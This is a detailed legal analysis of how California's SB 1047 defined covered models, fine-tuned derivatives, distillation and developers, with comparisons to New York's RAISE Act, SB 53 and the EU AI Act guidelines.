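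The penalty calculation used average cloud prices "at the time of training", while the cost test used prices at the start. The penalty calculation also did not mention the developer's assessment, so a company's own reasonable estimate could settle whether its model was covered, but the court would calculate the penalty itself. If the price fell steadily from $2 to $1.50 per chip-hour over a run of 81 million chip-hours, the cost would be $162 million under the cost test, while the base for penalties would probably be about $142 million.

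The text is less clear for a model made by large-scale fine-tuning. In the earlier example, Company A spent $150 million training a model and Company C spent $30 million fine-tuning it. The maximum first penalty would be $3 million if the computing power "used to train" C's model includes only C's $30 million of fine-tuning, or $18 million if it also includes A's $150 million of training.

The penalty was tied to the cost of compute, so it shrank as training became cheaper, even if the models became more dangerous. The cost test limited this effect for models trained from scratch, since those costing less than about $100 million were not covered. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders, which did not depend on the cost of training.

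### From compute cost to revenue

New York's legislature included the cost test in the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the largest AI models, which it passed in June 2025. That version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments brought the law closer to California's SB 53 and replaced the compute-cost test with a developer revenue threshold of $500 million a year.

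SB 53's approach to sparing small companies had changed in a similar way. Its July 2025 version had only a compute test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, proposed adding a requirement of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, according to the committee, the figure had risen to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns. It covers the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A developer below that figure whose model passes 10^26 operations still has some duties, including producing a short transparency report and reporting critical safety incidents.

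The July version of SB 53 also listed goals for any new definition the Attorney General wrote of which developers the law covered. A company should be able to tell before training whether the law applied to it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. SB 1047's cost test meets the first goal fairly well and the other two badly. A revenue test meets all three better, because a company knows last year's revenue before training and accountants have rules for calculating it. A revenue test also doesn't get weaker as chips improve.

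But a revenue test depends on the size of the company rather than the compute cost of the model. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in revenue raises a billion dollars from investors and trains a model with 3×10^26 operations, at a cloud cost of $300 million. SB 1047 would have imposed all its developer duties on the start-up, but SB 53 imposes only its lighter ones. Now suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.5×10^26 operations on cheap, efficient chips, at a cloud cost of $75 million. The company would have had no developer duties under SB 1047, but it is subject to SB 53 in full.

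## When a fine-tuned model became a new covered model

A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing covered model. Under section 22602(e)(1)(A)(ii) of the California Legislature's enrolled text, the fine-tuning had to use at least 3×10^25 operations, and those operations had to cost more than $10 million at the average price of cloud computing when the fine-tuning started.

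Company C from the earlier example, which spent $30 million fine-tuning Company A's model, meets all three conditions. Only the cost of C's own computing power counts toward the $10 million, not A's $150 million or C's spending on staff and data.

The conditions also determined who was responsible for a modified model. Below the threshold, the result was a derivative, and A's duty of care extended to it. Above the threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, responsibility "switches over" to whoever did the fine-tuning. Even then, A's safety protocol had to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that someone would use its model to "create another covered model" in a dangerous way.

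### The starting model

Fine-tuning a model that was not covered did not trigger this rule, however much computing power it took. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was not covered, because its pretraining took only 3.8×10^25 operations. If Company G downloaded it and trained it with another 5×10^25, this would cost about $81 million at Meta's speed and $2 per chip-hour. G would far exceed both fine-tuning thresholds but still have no covered model. A company that used only 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune a model just over the training thresholds would have a covered model.

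G's model could still be covered if its whole training history counted as one training run of more than 10^26 operations, but the total here is only 8.8×10^25. If G had added 7×10^25 operations, the total would be 1.08×10^26, and the model's status would depend on whether Meta's training and G's counted as one run. It is harder to argue that they did than it was for Company E, which carried out both stages itself.

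The gap makes sense if the purpose of the rule was to divide responsibility between two companies. Meta had no developer duties for Llama 3.1 405B, so there was nothing to transfer to G. The gap makes less sense if the purpose was to find dangerous models, because G's model has had almost as much training as one that the bill would cover.

A company could also avoid the rule through distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one's outputs. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or its derivative, but distillation adjusts the weights of a different model. If the new model's own training used fewer than 10^26 operations, it would not be covered, even if it was trained entirely on a covered model's outputs.

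A more basic problem is that, read literally, the rule would almost never apply to anyone except the original developer. It refers to fine-tuning "a covered model", but the bill classifies even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. Company C downloaded a copy of A's weights, so strictly speaking it fine-tuned a derivative. The Legislature can't have meant this, since the definitions of "fine-tuning" and "developer" both mention derivatives alongside covered models. A court would almost certainly have read the rule to include derivatives.

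A fine-tuner also had to find out whether its starting model was covered, which depended on how many operations the original developer had used to train it and what they had cost. The developer may have assessed that cost privately. The enrolled text helped somewhat by requiring developers of covered models to publish a redacted safety protocol, so a fine-tuner that found one for its starting model could tell that the model was covered. If there was no published protocol, the model might not be covered, or its developer might have ignored the law.

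### Adding up fine-tuning runs

People often fine-tune open-weight models that others have already fine-tuned. Suppose Company H uses 2×10^25 operations to fine-tune A's model and publishes the result, and Company J then uses another 2×10^25 to fine-tune H's version. The fine-tuning behind J's model totals 4×10^25 operations, but neither company has reached 3×10^25 on its own.

Calvin explained that the August amendments settled this case by giving a person obligations only if that person did the full threshold amount of fine-tuning. He reasoned that a later user could not know the total, because an open model may have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release. H and J are therefore not developers, and A remains responsible for taking reasonable care over a model that other companies have fine-tuned with a total of 4×10^25 operations.

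Companies might try to exploit this by splitting one large run between them. Calvin expected ordinary common-law principles to prevent that. The bill's definition of "person" gives his view some support, because it includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If H and J agreed to share the work, a court could treat them as one person who had used 4×10^25 operations.

The bill was less clear about a company that fine-tunes the same model twice. If C uses 2×10^25 operations in January and another 2×10^25 in June, the natural reading is that it created the June model with 4×10^25 operations of fine-tuning, which would make that model a covered model. But C would have had to meet some requirements before training, and in January it may not have planned the second run. Company E had the same difficulty with training in two stages.

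The rule also had no exception for the original developer. Suppose developer A finishes its main training run of 2×10^26 operations and then uses another 5×10^25 on reinforcement learning. If the model was already a "trained" covered model after the main run and the reinforcement learning exposed it to "additional data", as the bill's definition of fine-tuning required, then A has fine-tuned its own model into a second covered model. This would probably add little work, because A needed a safety protocol for the first model anyway. But A would have to make sure the protocol covered the second model before starting the reinforcement learning.

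### The 25 per cent rule of 5 June

Before June 2024, the bill counted any modified copy of a model as a "derivative model," no matter how much someone had changed it. The only exception was for an "entirely independently trained" model. If someone had downloaded a covered model and trained it with ten times the original compute, the result would still have been a derivative of the original.

Developers of open-weight models objected to being held responsible for other people's work. Transformer's news report *Wiener* describes a town hall at which the senator promised to address this. He said the original developer would no longer be liable for what a model did once someone else had significantly fine-tuned it, and that an amendment would soon make this clear.

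Under the California Legislature's 5 June text, a fine-tuned model was no longer a derivative if the fine-tuning took more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original. For A's model, trained with 2×10^26 operations, the limit was 5×10^25.

A percentage limit rises with the compute used to train the original model, but a fine-tuner cannot calculate it without knowing that compute, which developers often keep secret. The 5 June text therefore required a developer that offered its model in a form people could fine-tune to give fine-tuners enough information to work out whether they had passed the limit. The developer did not have to state its training compute directly, but a fine-tuner who was told the limit could work it out. For example, if the limit was 5×10^25 operations, a quarter of the original compute, the total was 2×10^26.

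The percentage rule also left a gap in responsibility. Passing 25 per cent meant that the new model was not a derivative, but it was a covered model only if it had been trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Suppose C had fine-tuned A's model with 6×10^25 operations. The text did not specify whether A's operations counted towards the total for C's model. If they did not, the result was neither a derivative of A's model nor a covered model, and nobody had duties for it. If they did, C had a covered model trained with 2.6×10^26 operations.

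### The fixed figure of 20 June

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection closed the gap by making large-scale fine-tuning a second way to create a covered model. It also replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations. Fine-tuning a covered model with less than that produced a derivative, and fine-tuning it with more produced a new covered model, so every fine-tuned version fell into one group or the other.

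The committee said it rewrote this part of the bill mainly to close a different loophole. The 5 June text exempted derivative models from most requirements but did not say that a derivative had to belong to someone other than the original developer. A company could therefore train a covered model, copy it onto other hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. The committee made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. It also redefined "developer" to focus on people in a position to comply.

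With a fixed figure in the statute, C no longer needed to know A's exact training total, which A could keep secret. C could calculate its operations from its own plans and compare them with that figure, but it still had to know whether A's model was covered.

The fixed threshold was simpler, but it did not rise with the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations, 25 per cent is exactly 3×10^25, so the old and new rules set the same threshold. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the percentage rule would have required 2.5×10^26 operations of fine-tuning, but the fixed rule required only 3×10^25. A company could then become responsible for a model after using 3 per cent as much computing power as its original developer.

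### The $10 million floor

The June and July versions of the bill had no cost test for fine-tuning, so Orrick's July summary mentions only the 3×10^25 figure. Wiener's side announced the additional $10 million requirement on 15 August, after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers.

Calvin described the $10 million figure as a permanent threshold to protect the open-source ecosystem. The state could change the compute figure from 2027, so people who fine-tuned open models had no guarantee that it would stay high. The $10 million figure gave them a guarantee because only the Legislature could lower it. *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, an article in the education technology magazine THE Journal, similarly reported that the change focused the bill on larger projects.

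At 2024 prices, anyone who met the compute test would also have met the $10 million cost test. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, 3×10^25 operations take about 24 million hours on an H100 chip, which cost about $49 million at $2 an hour. Even at Jack Clark's low estimate of 70 cents per 10^18 operations, the cost is $21 million. At Meta's speed, the price of an H100 would have had to fall to about 41 cents an hour for the two tests to be equivalent.

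The $10 million cost floor would have mattered if the agency had lowered the compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys 5 million chip-hours, or about 6×10^24 operations. Suppose the agency reduced the threshold to 10^24 operations. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with 3×10^24 operations would meet the compute test but spend only about $5 million, so it would not have a new covered model. Lowering the threshold below about a fifth of its original level would therefore have had no further effect unless prices rose.

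Cheaper computing would have had the same effect without any action by the agency. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and the price halves every two years, 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million in 2024, $15 million in 2026 and $7.5 million in 2028. From about 2027, that much fine-tuning would cost less than the $10 million minimum. As prices kept falling, a company could do more and more fine-tuning without creating a new covered model, and the original developer would remain responsible for the results.

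### The committee's doubt about small changes

The Assembly committee adopted the 3×10^25 fine-tuning threshold but doubted that it was set at the right level. Its analysis described a "more serious issue" with this figure than with the threshold for training from scratch, because fine-tuning takes far less computing power. The committee worried about the original developer, who was responsible for every version of the model below the fine-tuning threshold.

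The committee compared the 13 trillion tokens reported for GPT-4's training with the 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, that OpenAI said can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Yet the bill made the original developer responsible for changes involving up to "nearly 1/3 the original compute". The committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

The model in the earlier example, with 1.5 trillion weights and 13 trillion training tokens, took 1.17×10^26 operations to train. On the usual estimate, fine-tuning it on 200,000 tokens takes 1.8×10^18 operations, which is about an hour and a half of work for one chip at Meta's speed, or $3 at $2 an hour. Reaching 3×10^25 operations would take 3.3 trillion tokens and about $49 million. The original developer was responsible for any version fine-tuned with fewer operations than that.

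The GPT-4 figure comes from a leak, but even if the true total were a tenth as large, the original training would still have used 6.5 million times as many tokens as the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning half of the comparison is weaker, because OpenAI's guidance describes when customers start to see a difference, which might be a more formal tone or a new output format. Such a change does not show that 100 examples can give a model the ability to help build a weapon.

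A small amount of fine-tuning can affect a model's safety without adding any new ability. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a newsletter article from Understanding AI, reported that research has shown fine-tuning can easily remove a model's safety guardrails. If a model can already produce dangerous information but is trained to refuse, removing the refusals may be enough to make that information available. The article suggested that a company like Meta, which can't stop people from doing this to a model it has published, might only be able to comply with SB 1047 by not publishing the weights.

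A lower threshold would have moved responsibility from the original developer to the fine-tuner, who may be a student or a small company, without solving this problem. At a threshold of 200,000 tokens, someone who spent $3 fine-tuning A's model would have needed a safety protocol, an annual outside audit and the ability to shut the model down. A would also have had less reason to test whether its safeguards survive cheap tampering, because anyone who removed them would have taken over the responsibility. Setting the fine-tuning threshold therefore meant choosing who should bear the risk, and the bill put most of it on the company that spent more than $100 million.

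The August amendments also lightened that responsibility. The June text required "reasonable assurance" that a developer's models and their derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final version required "reasonable care", which Calvin described as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The committee had written of the original developer "guaranteeing" safety within the threshold, but the enrolled text did not require that. A developer could meet the standard by testing what happens when someone fine-tunes its model and taking sensible precautions. The threshold doesn't answer the much harder question of whether it could ever be reasonable to publish the weights of a model that becomes dangerous after $3 of fine-tuning.

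The committee's remedy was to let the state adjust the figure by regulation, since it expected researchers to learn more about how much fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model unsafe. The $10 million floor, which came two months later, limited how far the state could adjust it. A regulator could not have used 200,000 tokens as the threshold, even if convinced that was enough to make a model dangerous.

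### The European one-third rule

The European Union faced the same question under its AI Act, which puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself.

Under the guidelines, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, explains that the indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

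This is close to California's abandoned 25 per cent rule, and it raises the same problem when the original developer keeps its training compute secret. The Commission dealt with this by setting default thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The original developer therefore does not have to disclose anything, but the default can be much stricter than a threshold based on the real figure. For A's model, a third of the real compute is 6.7×10^25 operations, twenty times the default of 3.3×10^24.

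The California Legislature replaced a percentage with a fixed number, and the European Commission did the reverse. The Commission's earlier draft used a fixed number of about 3×10^21 operations, as the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran describes in *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final guidelines replaced it with a share of the original model's compute.

The table shows how much fine-tuning it takes to pass each threshold.

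| Compute used to train the original model | SB 1047, 5 June text | SB 1047, enrolled text | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8×10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | No duties for the original | No fine-tuning rule | 1.3×10^25 |
| 1.1×10^26 | 2.8×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 3.7×10^25 |
| 2×10^26 (Company A) | 5×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 6.7×10^25 |
| 10^27 | 2.5×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 3.3×10^26 |

Company C, which fine-tuned A's model with 4×10^25 operations, meets the test in SB 1047's enrolled text but not the European one. Company G, which added 5×10^25 operations to Llama 3.1 405B, meets only the European test. The European rule applies to models of any size within the AI Act's scope, so, unlike California's, it covers large modifications of models trained with just under 10^26 operations.

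Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the European guidelines, a model always remains the same model when its original provider continues to train it, before or after release. The one-third threshold applies only to other companies. A's 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning might have created a second covered model in California but would not create a new model in Europe.

A modifier that passes the European threshold usually has fewer duties than C would have had under SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a guide by an advocacy group, says that the modifier's documentation, summary of training data and copyright policy need to cover only the modification. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. A company that passed the threshold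 with a model of A's size would therefore be in much the same position as C.

Neither rule would cover the committee's example of fine-tuning on 100 training examples. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the Commission's threshold as high and says most fine-tuning will fall below it, so those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

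## Covered model derivatives: copies and smaller modifications

Most people who use a large AI model use a copy, often a slightly altered one. Under SB 1047, such a copy was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer remained responsible for much of what it might do. Section 22602(f) of the enrolled text lists four kinds of derivative.

### The four kinds

The simplest covered model derivative is an unmodified copy. Company B has one because it downloaded Company A's weights and runs them unchanged. A also has one if it copies the weights from its training machines to the machines that serve customers. The copy and the original are identical, and the bill had no rule for telling them apart. No such rule was necessary because A had duties for both.

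A copy is also a derivative if someone has made post-training modifications to it that are "unrelated to fine-tuning". Suppose Company K connects A's model to a web browser and a program that runs the code the model writes. The weights are unchanged, but the model can now do things on websites that it could not do on its own. Removing a filter that blocks answers about explosives would also count.

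Quantized models are harder to classify. People often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper chips. A quantized model is not an unmodified copy, and it is a post-training modification only if its capabilities have changed. Quantization usually makes a model slightly worse, which is arguably a change in capabilities, so a quantized model is probably a derivative.

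A fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations. For example, Company L spends $15 million and uses 2×10^25 operations to fine-tune A's model to draft contracts. The enrolled text also set a cost condition, which L's run meets. That condition causes most of the problems described below.

The last kind is a copy combined with other software, as in a hospital program that uses A's model to write discharge letters. This overlaps with the post-training category, because the bill's definition of a post-training modification includes building a model into other software. Because the bill lists combined copies separately, they count as derivatives whether or not the combination changes what the model can do.

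A separate provision protected A when its model did not materially contribute to other software's ability to cause the harm. Suppose a program that runs a power grid uses A's model only to write daily reports, and a bug elsewhere in the program causes a blackout costing $600 million. The blackout would not be a "critical harm" under the bill.

### Copies the developer controlled

A had duties concerning derivatives of its model, whoever held them, while B, K and L had none from holding one. Before training, A had to plan tests of whether the model or its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against harm from derivatives, and to make sure that people could trace a derivative's actions back to that derivative. A could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would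 cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Other duties applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer". A had to protect those copies against theft and misuse, be able to shut them down, assign senior staff to oversee the work on them, and report safety incidents affecting them within 72 hours. This division reflects what A could do. Before publishing its weights, A could test what happens when a stranger alters them, but it could not shut down a copy on the stranger's computer afterwards.

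The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the shutdown duty did not apply to open-weight copies outside the developer's control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

The bill did not define "controlled", but some cases are easy. If A fine-tunes a copy on its own servers using training examples a customer uploaded, A controls the copy, even though the customer chose the data. If a thief steals the weights, A does not control the thief's copy, although A must report the theft.

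The shutdown duty is harder to apply to a negotiated licence. Suppose a bank runs A's model in its own data centre under a contract that lets A order it to stop. The California Legislature's 5 June text exempted models from the duty if the developer had licensed them on standard terms open to everyone, which described most open-weight releases but not the bank's contract. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions too difficult to interpret, and the committee replaced them with the word "controlled". The new wording was simpler, but it left open whether a contractual right to stop the bank counted as control.

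The limit on incident reports could also leave the state uninformed. If criminals used B's copy in a cyberattack, A would probably have had no duty to report it, even if A was the first to find out, because the incident did not affect A's own model or a derivative A controlled.

A was also not responsible for every harm that someone caused with a derivative. Calvin explained that if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, A's model did not cause or materially enable the harm. The sponsors described the test as whether the criminal could have caused the harm anyway.

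### The copying loophole

Until June 2024, the bill instead exempted derivatives, which it called "derivative models", from most of its requirements. The early drafts defined a developer as anyone who created, owned or had responsibility for a model, so without the exemption, someone like B might have become a developer by downloading a file.

The committee rewrote the definition mainly because the exemption could also protect A, which could have run its business on a copy of its own model and claimed that the copy was exempt.

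A court would probably have rejected A's argument. A would have had to meet the requirements that applied before training because it had trained the original. The duties before commercial use fell on the developer of the "nonderivative version", and A was still that developer when it used a copy. The June text also applied the shutdown and incident-reporting duties to copies in the developer's possession. But the wording left room for the argument, and a company could have used the dispute to delay.

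After the rewrite, B no longer needed an exemption because it had not trained anything. A also gained nothing by copying its model, since the copy was now a derivative under A's control.

### The gap for cheap fine-tuning

The committee's version of the fine-tuning category had no cost condition. A fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning used computing power "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations, and a new covered model if it used that amount or more. The two definitions overlapped only at exactly that amount. Foley & Lardner, summarising the July version, avoided the overlap by describing derivatives as fine-tuned with "less than" 3×10^25 operations.

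The August amendments added the $10 million cost test, which appears in almost the same words in both definitions in the enrolled text. A fine-tuned model counts as a new covered model if its fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million, and as a derivative if it used no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" also exceeds $10 million. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a separate copy of the bill in a database of AI policy documents, has the same wording, so it is not a misprint in one copy.

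The condition works in the first definition and fails in the second. If N is the number of operations and C is their cost, the definitions are:

- new covered model: N ≥ 3×10^25 and C > $10 million
- fine-tuned derivative: N ≤ 3×10^25 and C > $10 million

A fine-tuned model that fails either condition in the first definition should be a derivative, so the second definition should have read N < 3×10^25 *or* C ≤ $10 million. Read literally, the enrolled version leaves out every fine-tuning run that costs $10 million or less.

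The table applies both versions to fine-tuned copies of A's model. The first five rows use A's price of $75 million per 10^26 operations, and the last two assume the price has fallen to $20 million.

| Operations used in fine-tuning | Cost | June text | Enrolled text, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8×10^18 (100 examples) | A few dollars | Derivative | Neither |
| 5×10^24 | $3.75 million | Derivative | Neither |
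| 2×10^25 (Company L) | $15 million | Derivative | Derivative |
| Exactly 3×10^25 | $22.5 million | Both | Both |
| 4×10^25 (Company C) | $30 million | New covered model | New covered model |
| Exactly 3×10^25 | $6 million | Both | Neither |
| 4×10^25 | $8 million | New covered model | Neither |

At A's price, $10 million buys about 1.3×10^25 operations, so the literal category covers only runs between that amount and 3×10^25. Nearly all actual fine-tuning uses far less. The category would also have shrunk as computing became cheaper. Once 10^26 operations cost about $33 million, 3×10^25 would cost $10 million, and no run could meet both conditions. Under the earlier assumptions about falling prices, this would have happened in early 2027.

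The overlap at exactly 3×10^25 operations matters much less, because a company could avoid it by doing one more operation. If the state had set a new threshold from 2027, the overlap would have disappeared, since the definition of a covered model for that period requires the computing power to *exceed* the threshold. That definition also keeps the cost condition, so a new compute threshold could not have closed the gap for cheap runs.

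If the text were read literally, the gap would also have reopened the copying loophole. A could fine-tune its own model on 100 examples for a few dollars and argue that the result was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, and therefore that it had no duty to protect that copy, shut it down or report incidents affecting it.

### Whether the literal reading would have held

The Legislature almost certainly did not intend this. Calvin presented the $10 million floor as a protection for people who fine-tune open models, and nothing in his account suggests it was meant to relieve the original developer. The literal result would also be strange policy, because A would be responsible for a $15 million modification but not for a $3 one, although most people can afford the $3 modification and A can test for it more easily.

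The sponsors' summary defines a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. It is good evidence of what the bill's supporters thought the bill meant, but a court would give it less weight than a legislative committee's analysis because advocacy groups wrote it. The June committee analysis also supports the broad reading, because the committee wanted the original developer to be responsible for every fine-tuned version below the threshold. However, that analysis predates the cost condition by two months.

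Under Section 7 of the enrolled text, the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", so courts should prefer a reading that makes the law work over a narrow one that defeats it. This would have helped the Attorney General considerably here, since the narrow reading would remove almost all fine-tuned copies from a category designed to include them. A developer facing a penalty would reply that a court may interpret unclear words generously but cannot ignore a clear condition.

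Another reading of "which" in the definition of a derivative could close the gap. The word could refer to the 3×10^25 operations mentioned just before it, instead of the computing power that the fine-tuner actually used. The limit would then be 3×10^25 operations, the cost clause would merely state that this much computing costs more than $10 million, and every smaller run would produce a derivative. But the same phrase in the definition of a covered model sets a condition on the fine-tuner's own run, and courts usually presume that repeated words have the same meaning. The statement about cost would also become false once prices fell far enough.

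Even if a court accepted the literal reading, other parts of the definition would cover many of the excluded models. A fine-tuned copy with a web browser attached has also had a modification unrelated to fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned copy inside a chatbot has been combined with other software. Since people rarely use a model without other software, the software category alone might cover most cheaply fine-tuned models in use.

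That solution creates another problem, because the software category has no upper limit on fine-tuning. Company C created a new covered model with 4×10^25 operations of fine-tuning. If C builds it into a chatbot, the chatbot is also literally a copy of A's model combined with other software, and therefore a derivative of A's model. The 5 June text had prevented this by excluding heavily fine-tuned models, "including one combined with other software", but the committee's rewrite left those words out. A court would presumably have supplied the missing limit, so that A was not responsible for a model that C had taken over.

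A could also have trouble claiming that the bill did not cover its own lightly fine-tuned copy. The copy's weights still took 2×10^26 operations, costing $150 million, to produce, so the copy arguably meets the main definition of a covered model. But this argument would make nearly every derivative a covered model too, leaving the separate category for derivatives with little purpose.

The gap might not have mattered for A's most important duties. The safety protocol had to explain how A's tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which include fine-tuning at any price. The ban on release applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the *covered model* would "materially enable" a critical harm, and a model that becomes dangerous after $3 of fine-tuning has arguably done that. The gap would have mattered more for A's duties over copies it controlled, such as shutdown and cybersecurity,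 because those depended more directly on whether a copy was a covered model or a derivative.

Several summaries describe the fine-tuning category without mentioning the gap, and they differ on which models the category included. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that fine-tuned models had to reach 3×10^25 operations "to become non-derivative", which implies that all smaller ones were derivatives. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) listed fine-tuned copies as derivatives with no limit on operations or cost, which would include C's model. National Law Review used "covered model" to mean both the model and any derivative.

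Inside Global Tech's summary reversed the compute condition. It said a fine-tuned derivative had to use *at least* 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million, which is the rule for a new covered model. Under that summary, C's model would be a derivative and L's would not, the opposite of what the enrolled text provided.

The gap most likely arose because someone added the same cost condition wherever the 3×10^25 figure appeared, without noticing that one definition was meant to cover what the other left out. The bill had contained a similar slip before, a stray "in 2024" that the Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out in April. The August error came too late to correct in the same way, because the final votes followed within days.

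A smaller mismatch would have remained even if a court had repaired the cost condition. The $10 million figure in subdivision (e), which defines covered models, rose with inflation, but the one in subdivision (f), which defines derivatives, did not. With 3 per cent annual inflation, fine-tuning would need to cost more than $10.3 million to create a new covered model in 2026. A run that used 4×10^25 operations and cost $10.2 million would therefore be too cheap to create a covered model, but would exceed both limits for a derivative. By 2030 this could happen at costs between $10 million and about $11.6 million.

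### Distillation

All four categories begin with a copy of a covered model. Distillation, or training a new model on an existing one's outputs, does not copy the existing model's weights. Suppose Company M buys access to A's model, collects a trillion tokens of its answers, and trains a new 100-billion-weight model on them. Training takes about 6×10^23 operations and costs roughly $1 million at the speed and price used earlier for Meta's chips. The run is far too small to make the new model a covered model, and none of the derivative categories clearly applies.

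A model with different weights, and often a different size, is hard to describe as a "modified version" of A's, even if the sponsors' phrase might seem broader. It would be much easier to call M a fine-tuned copy if it had been made from a copy of A's weights, for example by deleting some of them and retraining the rest on A's answers.

The bill still partly regulated distillation through the original model. If A distilled its own model into a smaller product, it would be using a covered model for something other than training or evaluating that model, so it had to carry out its risk assessment first, even if it never sold the large model. And if M's model later helped somebody build a weapon, the Attorney General could argue that A's model had materially enabled the harm. But A had no clear duty to test the smaller models that others might train on its model's answers. The bill required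 A's protocol to address modifications of its model and the creation of another *covered* model, and M's model was neither.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 expressly covered distillation. Its definition of a "frontier model" included models over the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds, and any model distilled from one of them if the computing power for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. A developer would therefore have had to judge whether two models' capabilities were similar, a question close to the one that made California's benchmark test so hard to apply.

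The New York clause would not have covered M's $1 million model. If M had spent $6 million, the model would have been a frontier model, but M would still have had no duties, because the act's requirements applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause mattered mainly for companies like A. If A had distilled its model into one with 200 billion weights, using 10 trillion tokens, the training would have cost about $20 million. The smaller model would have been a frontier model in New York, but under SB 1047 it would have been neither a covered model nor, on the natural reading, a derivative.

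## Who counted as a developer

Section 22602(i) of SB 1047's enrolled text defined a developer as a person that "performs the initial training of a covered model". Company A did this by training a model from scratch, and Company C did it by large-scale fine-tuning.

The definition depended on whether a person had trained a model, so owning, selling or using one made no difference. A company that trained a covered model would have been a developer even if it never let anyone outside the company use it.

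The bill treated C's fine-tuning run as the initial training of a new covered model, even though C started with a model that A had already trained. C therefore had to meet the duties that applied before initial training, such as writing a safety protocol, before it started fine-tuning.

### Who was a "person"

The enrolled text's list of who counted as a "person" ended with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental, so a government agency could not be a developer. Stanford, a private university, would have become a developer by training a covered model, but the University of California, a state institution, probably would not have.

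The word "person" also determined who had duties as the operator of a computing cluster. SB 1047 planned a public cluster called CalCompute, which Calvin says the August amendments moved to the University of California system. The university would probably have had no duty to check the cluster's customers, but a private company that trained a covered model there would have been a developer.

A private company working for the federal government still counted as a person under the bill. The bill suspended the company's developer duties only where they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of the federal contract. If the company also sold the model to banks, the duties applied in full to those sales.

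The words "acting in concert" matter most for groups with no legal form. Suppose 1,000 volunteers each donate 2×10^23 operations, worth $150,000 at A's price, and together train one open model over the internet. No volunteer comes near the thresholds, but the group is a developer because it has used 2×10^26 operations costing $150 million. The bill did not specify which volunteer would write the protocol, hire the auditor or pay a penalty.

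Neither definition mentioned California, so under a literal reading a company that trained a covered model in Texas or France was also a developer. How far California could have enforced the bill's duties there is a question of constitutional law.

### The definition it replaced

The California Legislature's 5 June text defined a developer as a person who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model. This definition applied to AI models of any size, but other clauses limited the duties to covered models. The text excluded five groups: third-party machine-learning operations platforms (services that help customers build and run models), AI infrastructure platforms, computing clusters, application developers using "sourced models", and end-users.

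The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought these exclusions created loopholes. It asked whether OpenAI would fall outside the definition if it bought a computing cluster and used it only to train its next model. A court would probably have said no, because OpenAI would still have created the model. But the exclusions described kinds of business without limiting them to what the business was doing at the time. A company that trained a model and then used it to answer its own emails could have called itself an end-user. Company C could have called itself an application developer using a sourced model, even though it spent $30 million on fine-tuning.

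The old definition could also give one model several developers. If a laboratory created a model and an investor owned it, both were developers, and the text did not divide the duties between them. An investor that bought the model after training could not have written the protocol required before training. The committee replaced the list with a test of who trained the model, because that person is in a position to comply.

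### When the status began

The verb "performs" creates a timing problem, because a developer's first duties applied before anyone had performed any training. The sensible reading is that these duties fell on anyone about to start training a model that would meet the definition. That person had to forecast whether the run would pass both thresholds.

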